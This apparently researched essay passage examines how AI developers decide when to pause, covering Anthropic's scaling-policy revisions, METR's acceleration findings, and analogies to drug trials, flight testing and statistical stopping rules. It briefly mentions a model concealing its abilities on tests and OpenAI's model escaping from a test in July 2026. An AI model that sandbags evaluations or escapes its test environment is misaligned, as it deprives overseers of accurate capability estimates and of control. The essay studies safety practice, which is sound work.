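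In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its promise about ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised in 2023, which would have shown when a model was approaching the next level. Anthropic left the removal of the promise out of its main list of revisions, but showed it in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

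Stelling and colleagues noted that version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, still committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. It too had an exception for competition. If another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small".

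Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

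Anthropic appears to reason that if it stops alone, it will fall behind while less careful companies build the same thing. This argument has some merit, especially if a careful company in the lead can influence the others. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the conclusion. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

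Stelling and colleagues answer that if companies measure their risk against one another, they may all lower their standards together. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, describes Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and predicts that Anthropic would never have to slow down because at least one rival would always refuse. The change in version 3.0 is open to a similar objection. A pause that depends on having a significant lead is least likely when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

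In November 2026 Anthropic accepted one restriction that applies whatever its rivals do. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. A fixed wait leaves less room for argument than a requirement for "sufficient safeguards". Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. The objection is fair, because research that makes a model more reliable, for example, could count as either.

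### Testing Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. The company reaches it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two.

Zinner explains that under the second route, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can reach the threshold by either observing or expecting the doubling.

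The threshold concerns progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure came from informal polls and interviews. Even if it were accurate, a company whose staff wrote code 12 times as fast might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

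METR examined the pace of progress from mid-August to late October 2026. The company gave METR about 11 weeks of access, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on model training and about 15 interviews with key staff. According to the news outlet KSL, METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

According to a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a correct answer, so progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training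 compute as the explanation and found no obstacle likely to stop further acceleration within a year, though it wasn't confident about that.

The main evidence METR could publish was a score combining results from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside this interval, so the scores alone don't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

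The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he put the acceleration at about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) But she also reports a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who said the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had let METR publish.

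Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement, because the other evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed material.

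Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could cause the danger that the threshold is meant to limit. But it doesn't explain why no second independent group could examine the same evidence in confidence.

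### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

The dispute began with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to mid-July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

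METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work would produce about 11 days less than two years of progress at the earlier pace. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "less than a factor of 2" was technically correct but made the result seem further from the threshold than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. After reading METR's assessment of the situation in October, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

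METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report, too, relied substantially on non-public evidence.

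Anthropic's position then changed over about two weeks, in documents for its sale of shares. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and that it might be about to meet the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

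A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a report saying the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model and the later statement concerns a trend across models. But anyone who read only the report would have missed the more important news. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

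It makes sense for Anthropic to count expected progress, because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old, and a rule based only on scores would take effect late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast, and Anthropic kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. The company has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

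On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Five days later, investors learned from a filing that Anthropic had met the threshold, but the filing did not include the analysis.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this point include recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, greatly improving its security, and systematically testing its models for misalignment. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, a question it would have settled beforehand under a complete halting rule.

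### Which triggers an outsider could check

An outsider can check a trigger only if the company has defined it clearly and the evidence is available. Most of the seven policies lack a clear definition. Nobody outside xAI can determine whether xAI considers a risk "unjustifiable", and Google DeepMind does not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". xAI does give numbers for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but an outsider could confirm a disaster of that size only after it had happened.

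OpenAI and Anthropic have each set a numerical threshold for the acceleration of AI research. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, which requires an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with this pace sustained for several months. Progress at twice the earlier rate would meet Anthropic's condition on pace, while OpenAI's requires roughly five times the earlier rate. By the time OpenAI had confirmed several months of such progress, the accelerated research would already have produced new models.

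Public information isn't enough to check either number. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could still support the view that its pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models. An evaluator could therefore check Anthropic's threshold, but only with access to the company's records. Checking OpenAI's would require similar access.

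Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives an outsider enough to determine that the company must stop. METR could estimate how close Anthropic was to its threshold, but crossing it didn't require a halt. OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical threshold if its safeguards are insufficient, but an evaluator would have no published standard for judging them.

A test schedule would be easier to check. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set intervals in both time and computing power. Stelling and colleagues gave it full marks for this, but seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on the same criterion. If developers published the dates of their tests, anyone could see whether they had missed one, without access to the models or commercial secrets.

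## Raising exposure in small steps

A test schedule protects people only if little can go wrong between one test and the next. Drug companies and aircraft makers therefore limit how far each step goes beyond what they have already tested. AI developers have copied parts of this method, but they have a harder time knowing how big a step is.

### Choosing the first human dose

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes how a company can choose the first dose for healthy volunteers. The company starts with the highest dose that did not significantly increase harm in test animals compared with untreated ones, then converts it to a human equivalent. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so the company scales by body surface area instead of weight, dividing a rat's dose per kilogram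 by 6.2 and a dog's by 1.8. Finally, it divides the result by a safety factor, normally at least 10.

Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg/kg. Dividing by 6.2 gives a human equivalent of about 8 mg/kg, and dividing that by a safety factor of 10 gives about 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for a 60 kg person. Scaling by weight alone, with no safety factor, would have given 3,000 mg. If dogs tolerated only 9 mg/kg, the human equivalent would be 5 mg/kg and the first dose 30 mg. The company uses the lower figure unless it has a good reason to trust one species over the other.

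The factor of 10 is a convention that allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and for harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. The FDA recommends a larger factor if the harm is irreversible or comes without warning signs, if a slightly higher dose does much more damage, if the drug acts on something in the body that no earlier drug has targeted, or if animals are a poor guide to the drug's effects in people. How much larger is a matter of judgement.

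### Six volunteers in one morning

The German company TeGenero designed the antibody TGN1412 to adjust the immune system. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. The FDA scales large proteins such as antibodies by weight, so its default method would have allowed a first human dose of 5 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, a fiftieth of that.

On 13 March 2006, staff at Northwick Park Hospital in London dosed eight healthy men about ten minutes apart, giving six the drug and two a placebo. Within hours, the six who received the drug were in intensive care (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). Their immune systems had overreacted, and several of their organs failed. All six survived, but surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006). The two men on placebo had no such reaction, and the British regulator suspended the trial (The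 Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*).

The British government asked a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. TGN1412 had passed the standard tests before the trial, and investigators blamed the drug's own effect on the human immune system, which those tests had not predicted. Later research suggested that the tests missed this effect because the immune cells that reacted violently in the volunteers carry a receptor that the drug activates, while the same type of cell in the monkeys lacks it. The dose of 0.1 mg/kg was low compared with what the monkeys had tolerated, but by later estimates it was enough to occupy about nine-tenths of the volunteers' receptors.

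Duff's panel made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. For riskier drugs, the panel said companies should also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using human cells as well as animals, and start from that dose if it is lower than the one they would otherwise use. The panel also wanted staff to give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear before treating anyone else (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). European regulators adopted both ideas in 2007.

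Waiting after the first man's dose would probably have made the biggest difference. Even if TeGenero had misjudged the dose just as badly, a pause of a few hours would have spared five of the six men. Such a pause requires no understanding of the drug, provided that the harm appears quickly.

### Harm on the fifth day

In a drug trial at Rennes in France, the harm took longer to appear. In 2015 the contract research company Biotrial began testing BIA 10-2474, a drug for pain and other conditions, for the Portuguese company Bial. Some volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg and others took up to 20 mg a day for ten days, without serious harm. In January 2016 six more volunteers started taking 50 mg a day, all on the same day.

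One of the six participants fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose before halting the trial. The first man died a week after falling ill, and four of the others suffered neurological injuries. The man who died had taken 250 mg in total, while members of the previous group had tolerated 200 mg over ten days, so a small increase over a tolerable exposure can evidently be fatal.

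A scientific committee convened by the French medicines agency thought the drug had most likely acted on brain targets other than the intended enzyme. The 50 mg dose was 10 to 40 times what the committee estimated was needed to block that enzyme completely, so the extra exposure had little medical purpose. The committee also criticised the jump from 20 to 50 mg, because a cautious trial takes smaller steps as the dose rises. Government inspectors separately faulted Biotrial for giving the others another dose before finding out enough about the sick man's condition, for not telling them about it so they could reconsider taking part, and for informing the authorities late.

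The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 to cover the later steps as well as the first. Companies should now justify every dose increase and review the previous group's results before making it. They should also set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the dose beyond which no further benefit is likely.

### The rule about surprises in flight testing

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, loads and angles at which it is known to fly safely. Test pilots call the gradual widening of this range envelope expansion. Before each flight, engineers use wind tunnels and simulations to predict how the aircraft will behave at the next test point. The crew follows a test card that lists the manoeuvre, settings and limits. Afterwards, the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction, and if the two agree, they move on to another point.

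If a test result differs from the prediction, the sequence should stop, even if nobody was in danger. According to the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". This is because engineers use the same calculations to judge whether later test points are safe. If they expect a wing to stall at 14 degrees and it stalls at 12, the crew may well land safely, but the calculations for the following flights are probably wrong too.

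### The Gulfstream G650

In 2010 and 2011 Gulfstream tested takeoffs of a new business jet, the G650. The company had guaranteed that the jet could use a 6,000-foot runway, which required low takeoff speeds. An aircraft flying slowly has to meet the air at a steeper angle to get enough lift. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A wing stalls at a shallower angle near the ground than higher up, and Gulfstream underestimated this difference. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs how one of the tests ended in a crash.

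| Test | Angle at which the right wing stalled | Gulfstream's estimate | The test team's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 11.6° | 12.2° | The pilot raised the nose too far |
| 14 March 2011 | 11° | 12.2° | The aircraft slipped sideways while a stabilising system was off |
| 2 April 2011 | 11.2° | 13.1° | None, because the aircraft crashed |

In both earlier events, the jet rolled eight degrees to the right just after leaving the ground, and the crew recovered. After the first, the team repeated the test immediately. After the second, the pilots initially thought the wing had stalled, and the engineer leading the tests was worried they were right. But the instruments had recorded an angle of 11.5 degrees, and he expected no stall below 13, which was even higher than the company's estimate at the time. He and a senior pilot therefore ruled out a stall, using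 the prediction to dismiss the evidence against it.

Gulfstream had thoroughly investigated similar rolls on two earlier jets. In those cases a wingtip had struck the runway or the aircraft had landed hard, whereas the G650's wingtip had not touched the runway in either of its two rolls before the crash. The company had no formal system for reporting such events during test flights, and several senior managers did not hear about either G650 roll until after the crash.

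The team had another warning when the jet kept exceeding its target speed shortly after takeoff. They tried to solve this by changing how the pilots raised the nose, but the target was too low, by 15 knots on the final flight according to Gulfstream's later calculations. In March, engineers also raised the angle that triggered the stall warning, because the warnings were interrupting tests. This nearly halved the supposed safety margin, from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. Even at the old setting of 11.6 degrees, the warning would have come too late on 2 April.

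Gulfstream had publicly committed to certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the crash, the FAA complained in a letter about the "overly aggressive schedule". One Gulfstream director told investigators that management avoided extending the deadline because people would then work less urgently. The company denied that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident. But it conceded that its ambitious timetable might have made staff reluctant to challenge assumptions, which seems close to what it denied.

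The day before the crash, the lead engineer told the team to abandon a takeoff if the nose rose to 11 degrees early in it. But the limit wasn't on the test cards, staff had different ideas about how long such limits applied, and nobody on the ground was assigned to watch for it. An engineer in the monitoring trailer twice remarked that the nose was high, but her colleagues on board dismissed the remarks.

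On the twelfth takeoff of the day, with the right engine throttled back to imitate a failure, the right wing stalled as the jet left the ground. The wingtip hit the runway, and the jet slid into a concrete structure and caught fire. The two pilots and two engineers on board survived the impact but died from smoke and burns.

Gulfstream resumed other test flights in late May 2011 but suspended takeoff performance tests until December. By then it had recalculated the speeds and tried them in a simulator. Engineers at the test site now compared each takeoff with a simulation in real time. If the aircraft behaved abnormally, they would stop until they had a satisfactory explanation. The company also appointed a safety officer who reported directly to its president. It kept the 6,000-foot guarantee partly by increasing the engines' thrust by 5 per cent, and the FAA certified the jet in September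 2012, about a year later than planned. The NTSB found that the data from the two earlier rolls would have been enough to correct the estimate, so pausing to analyse them would probably have delayed the programme far less than the crash did.

### Steps for an AI model

An AI developer can increase exposure by training a model further, giving it more tools and access, or letting more people use it. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers all three. It calls for developers who sign it to run lighter tests at trigger points defined in advance, such as an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a level of user access.

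Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the most exact rule for training, and the closest thing AI developers have had to the FDA's safety factor. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also aimed to set its warning tests so that a model that didn't trigger them would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model that triggered no warning in one round shouldn't have been able to become dangerous before the next.

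If a developer tests a model each time its training computation grows fourfold, the time between tests gets longer as training proceeds. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady rate and will use 100 times the computation of the last model tested. The developer would test on days 4, 16 and 64, and again at the end. It would run no tests for the 48 days between the second and third, though the model would already be well beyond any it had studied before the run. A developer therefore also needs a limit on the number of days between tests, and Anthropic's policy included one.

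Developers can also try a small run before a large one, as OpenAI did in August 2026. When the company paused model workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access, it assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic's two-week ban on using a new frontier model for capability research leaves time to study the model in safer work first.

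These practices concern when to test and how much access to give. Flight testers would also write down a prediction before each step. Before the next fourfold step, for example, a developer might predict that the model will solve 20 to 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and decide to halt at 45. If the model solves 38, it is still under the limit, but the developer has misjudged how quickly its ability is growing and should find out why before continuing. A score of 8 would also need explaining, because the test may be broken or the model may be concealing what it can do.

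### Can small models predict large ones?

This approach works only if developers can make useful predictions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives some evidence that they can. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

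RL was less predictable until recently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to the early results of RL runs and used them to predict later ones, including for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The predicted scores were for problems similar to those in training, but a developer worried about hacking needs to predict an ability that it may never have trained directly.

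Predictions about particular skills are much less reliable than predictions of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A developer could therefore predict a model's loss almost perfectly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

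Some sudden jumps result from how researchers keep score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. Steady improvement on the steps then produces a steep rise in completed attacks. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it completes 35 per cent of attacks, and at 99 per cent it completes 90 per cent.

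This helps testers, who can measure the individual steps and anticipate the rise. But the harm to victims comes from the whole attack, so the danger does rise steeply. The FDA would treat such a steep curve as a reason for a larger safety factor. Large steps in training can also cause jumps, as Toby Ord argued about Anthropic's Mythos.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike a drug that has been through a trial, a finished model can still gain abilities from new tools, better instructions or a little extra training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance on a relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, typically for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. One such improvement could exceed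 a fourfold testing interval without any large training run, and two could exceed the sixfold buffer several times over. Developers should therefore treat each new tool or technique as a separate step and test the model again.

AI developers also have no conversion factor like the 6.2 the FDA uses for doses. The FDA's method rests on decades of comparisons between animals and people, and it still failed to predict TGN1412's effects in people. Developers have studied far fewer generations of models, and they change the training methods each time. A small model may have no dangerous ability, so testing it may reveal little about the large one, just as testing TGN1412 on monkeys revealed little about what it would do to the volunteers.

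Limiting the number of users does not reliably limit the harm. A drug given to one trial volunteer can injure only that person, but a model that escapes from a single test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can reach thousands of computers. A developer can keep exposure small at the first step only if the model runs in a secure environment.

Several of the FDA's reasons for extra caution also apply to frontier models. A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights, may get little warning of a new ability, and has few earlier cases to learn from. These are good reasons to take steps smaller than fourfold, particularly once a model has surprised its developer. More frequent tests would take time and computing power, but far less than training takes.

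## When accumulating test results should stop the work

Frequent tests produce many results, and most of them are ambiguous. A severe side effect in one patient may be bad luck or the first sign of a dangerous drug. A model that completes one cyberattack in ten attempts is just as hard to judge. Medical researchers have rules for when such results should stop a trial. Most of the mathematics behind these rules also applies to AI, but AI tests often violate its assumptions.

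### Three patients at a time

Most early trials of cancer drugs follow the "3+3" rule. Before the trial, researchers list the dose-limiting toxicities, the side effects severe enough to count against raising the dose. These are usually grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal), according to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*. Three patients then take the starting dose.

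- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients take a higher dose.
- If one of them does, three more patients take the same dose. The researchers raise it only if none of these three has a dose-limiting toxicity.
- If two or more patients at one dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the dose is too high and the researchers go back to a lower one.

Suppose each patient has a probability p of a dose-limiting toxicity. The chance that all of the first three escape it is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them has it is 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all escape it. The total probability of moving to a higher dose is therefore

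(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

This comes to about 91 per cent if p is 10 per cent, 49 per cent if p is 30 per cent and 17 per cent if p is 50 per cent. So researchers would still raise a dose that severely harms half of all patients about one time in six. The cancer trial described earlier gave the dose to all six patients at once, and would have missed that danger 11 per cent of the time. The 3+3 rule misses it more often because researchers can raise the dose if the first three patients avoid severe harm, but it also exposes fewer people.

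The rule can also stop a trial too early. Researchers often look for the dose at which about 30 per cent of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, as *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* explains. If the true rates at the first three doses are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the trial has a 36 per cent chance of stopping before anyone takes the third dose, the one the researchers are looking for.

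Newer designs, such as the continual reassessment method, use a statistical model. Researchers start with an estimated curve relating dose to toxicity, update it with the results from every dose so far, and use it to choose the next dose. The 3+3 rule uses only the results from the current dose. *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* notes that ignoring the other results leaves more patients than necessary on poor doses. The FDA considers model-based designs more likely to find the right maximum dose, according to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*.

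Statisticians overwhelmingly agree that the 3+3 design is inferior, but most early trials still use it. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest the only reason may be that it is simple to explain. Simplicity is useful in a halting rule, because a doctor can apply it on the spot and nobody can argue about the model.

### Looking at the data more than once

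Larger trials compare a treatment with an alternative. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This works for a single look at the data, but if they look five times and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. It would be about 23 per cent with five separate sets of data, but each look includes the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false alarm rate was above 8 per cent with two looks and 11 per cent with four.

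Researchers correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The table shows three ways of doing so in a trial with five equally spaced looks. The researchers may stop at a look if the p-value is lower than the number shown. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
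| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries as thresholds for considering whether to stop a trial because a treatment clearly works. Pocock's boundary uses the same p-value threshold at every analysis. This makes an early stop easier, but a trial that runs to the end then needs a p-value below 0.016 instead of roughly 0.05. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires the running total of the difference to pass a fixed amount, which is almost impossible with a fifth of the data and much easier with all of it. With one interim look, the O'Brien-Fleming correction raised the maximum number of participants in simulations by less than 4 per cent.

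An AI developer who tests many checkpoints has a worse version of this problem, because each test uses fresh attempts. If a harmless model has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in each test, a run with 20 tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. The developer can repeat any test that raises an alarm, but must then combine the old and new results. Otherwise, the developer could keep retesting until the model passes, and a dangerous model with a 20 per cent chance of passing each test would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries.

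### Less evidence for harm than for benefit

Researchers often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* justifies this on the grounds that patient safety comes first. Stopping early for benefit also takes stronger evidence because doctors won't adopt a new treatment on thin evidence. To abandon an experimental treatment, researchers need only show that continuing is a bad idea.

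Clinical trials set different boundaries for stopping because of harm. A trial of lung ventilation, described in *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, used a p-value of 0.01 for increased deaths, ten times Peto's interim boundary of 0.001. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of treatments for cardiac arrest, was to stop for harm only if the one-sided p-value fell below 0.0005.

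Someone has to see the results to apply these boundaries, but doctors who know which treatment is doing better may treat their patients differently. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work on the trial. The committee sees the results for each treatment and advises the people in charge of the trial, though regulators can also order a halt.

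*When enough is enough* (Todd, Heyderman and colleagues, 2013) describes how such a committee stopped a trial called FEAST. The trial enrolled children with severe fever and poor circulation in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Two groups received a bolus, a large amount of intravenous fluid given quickly, and a control group received only slow maintenance fluids. Boluses were routine in rich countries but much less common in African hospitals.

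Before each meeting, the trial's statisticians wrote two reports. The open report pooled the results for all the children and went to both the committee and the trial's managers. The closed report, which went only to the committee, separated deaths and other serious events by treatment. The committee looked at the results five times. It could recommend continuing, stopping the whole trial, stopping one treatment or one subgroup of patients, or changing the protocol.

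| Data up to | Children | Died within 48 hours, bolus | Died within 48 hours, control | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 406 | 9.5% | 13.5% | 0.22 |
| August 2009 | 844 | 10.3% | 11.1% | 0.71 |
| December 2009 | 1,337 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 0.50 |
| June 2010 | 2,196 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 0.06 |
| November 2010 | 2,987 | 10.2% | 7.0% | 0.004 |

At first, boluses seemed to save lives. Anyone who had acted on that result would have recommended a treatment that turned out to be harmful.

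The committee had agreed to stop the trial for benefit if the p-value fell below 0.002, but it had set no threshold for harm. In July 2010, when the results had begun to look bad, the trial's leaders, who couldn't see the results by treatment, proposed doubling the fluid given in the first hour. The committee didn't object, partly because an objection might have revealed those results. Some investigators took its approval as a sign that boluses were working. Between the June and November cut-offs, 54 of another 513 children in the bolus groups died, compared with 13 of another 258 in the control group.

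In January 2011 the committee unanimously recommended stopping. The p-value of 0.004 had not reached the boundary for benefit, but the members agreed that stopping for harm required less evidence. The trial's leaders stopped it immediately. If the committee had adopted a harm boundary of 0.01 at the start, the trial would have stopped at the same interim analysis. That would have saved no lives, but the members wouldn't have had to settle the standard after seeing the deaths.

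### Three successes in ten attempts

Suppose an AI model completes a dangerous hacking task in 3 of 10 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent. This interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If the model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 40 per cent.

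The uncertainty matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a 30 per cent success rate, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Even at 7 per cent, the chance is about half. A developer worried about what a thief could do with the model should therefore take a result of 3 out of 10 seriously without waiting for a better estimate.

A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean results to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. That takes roughly 3 divided by p tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. At this confidence level, a developer needs 299 clean tests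 to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

Kaur argues that benchmarks are still useful for common harms. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by a factor of only 1.3. A developer can therefore rule out frequent failures with a few hundred prompts but learns very little about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes a halting rule is meant to prevent.

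Some dangerous tasks are so long that no model has completed them. Developers may divide such a task into milestones and start the model at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. It calculates how many tries at individual milestones the model could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. With 97.5 per cent confidence, the limit is 169 tries if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and 10 if the model keeps its progress.

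A hacking agent that has stolen a password can often keep it after its next step fails, so the smaller number is probably the safer guide. Both numbers rest on the assumption that the model does no better at any milestone in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

### Many runs of the same test

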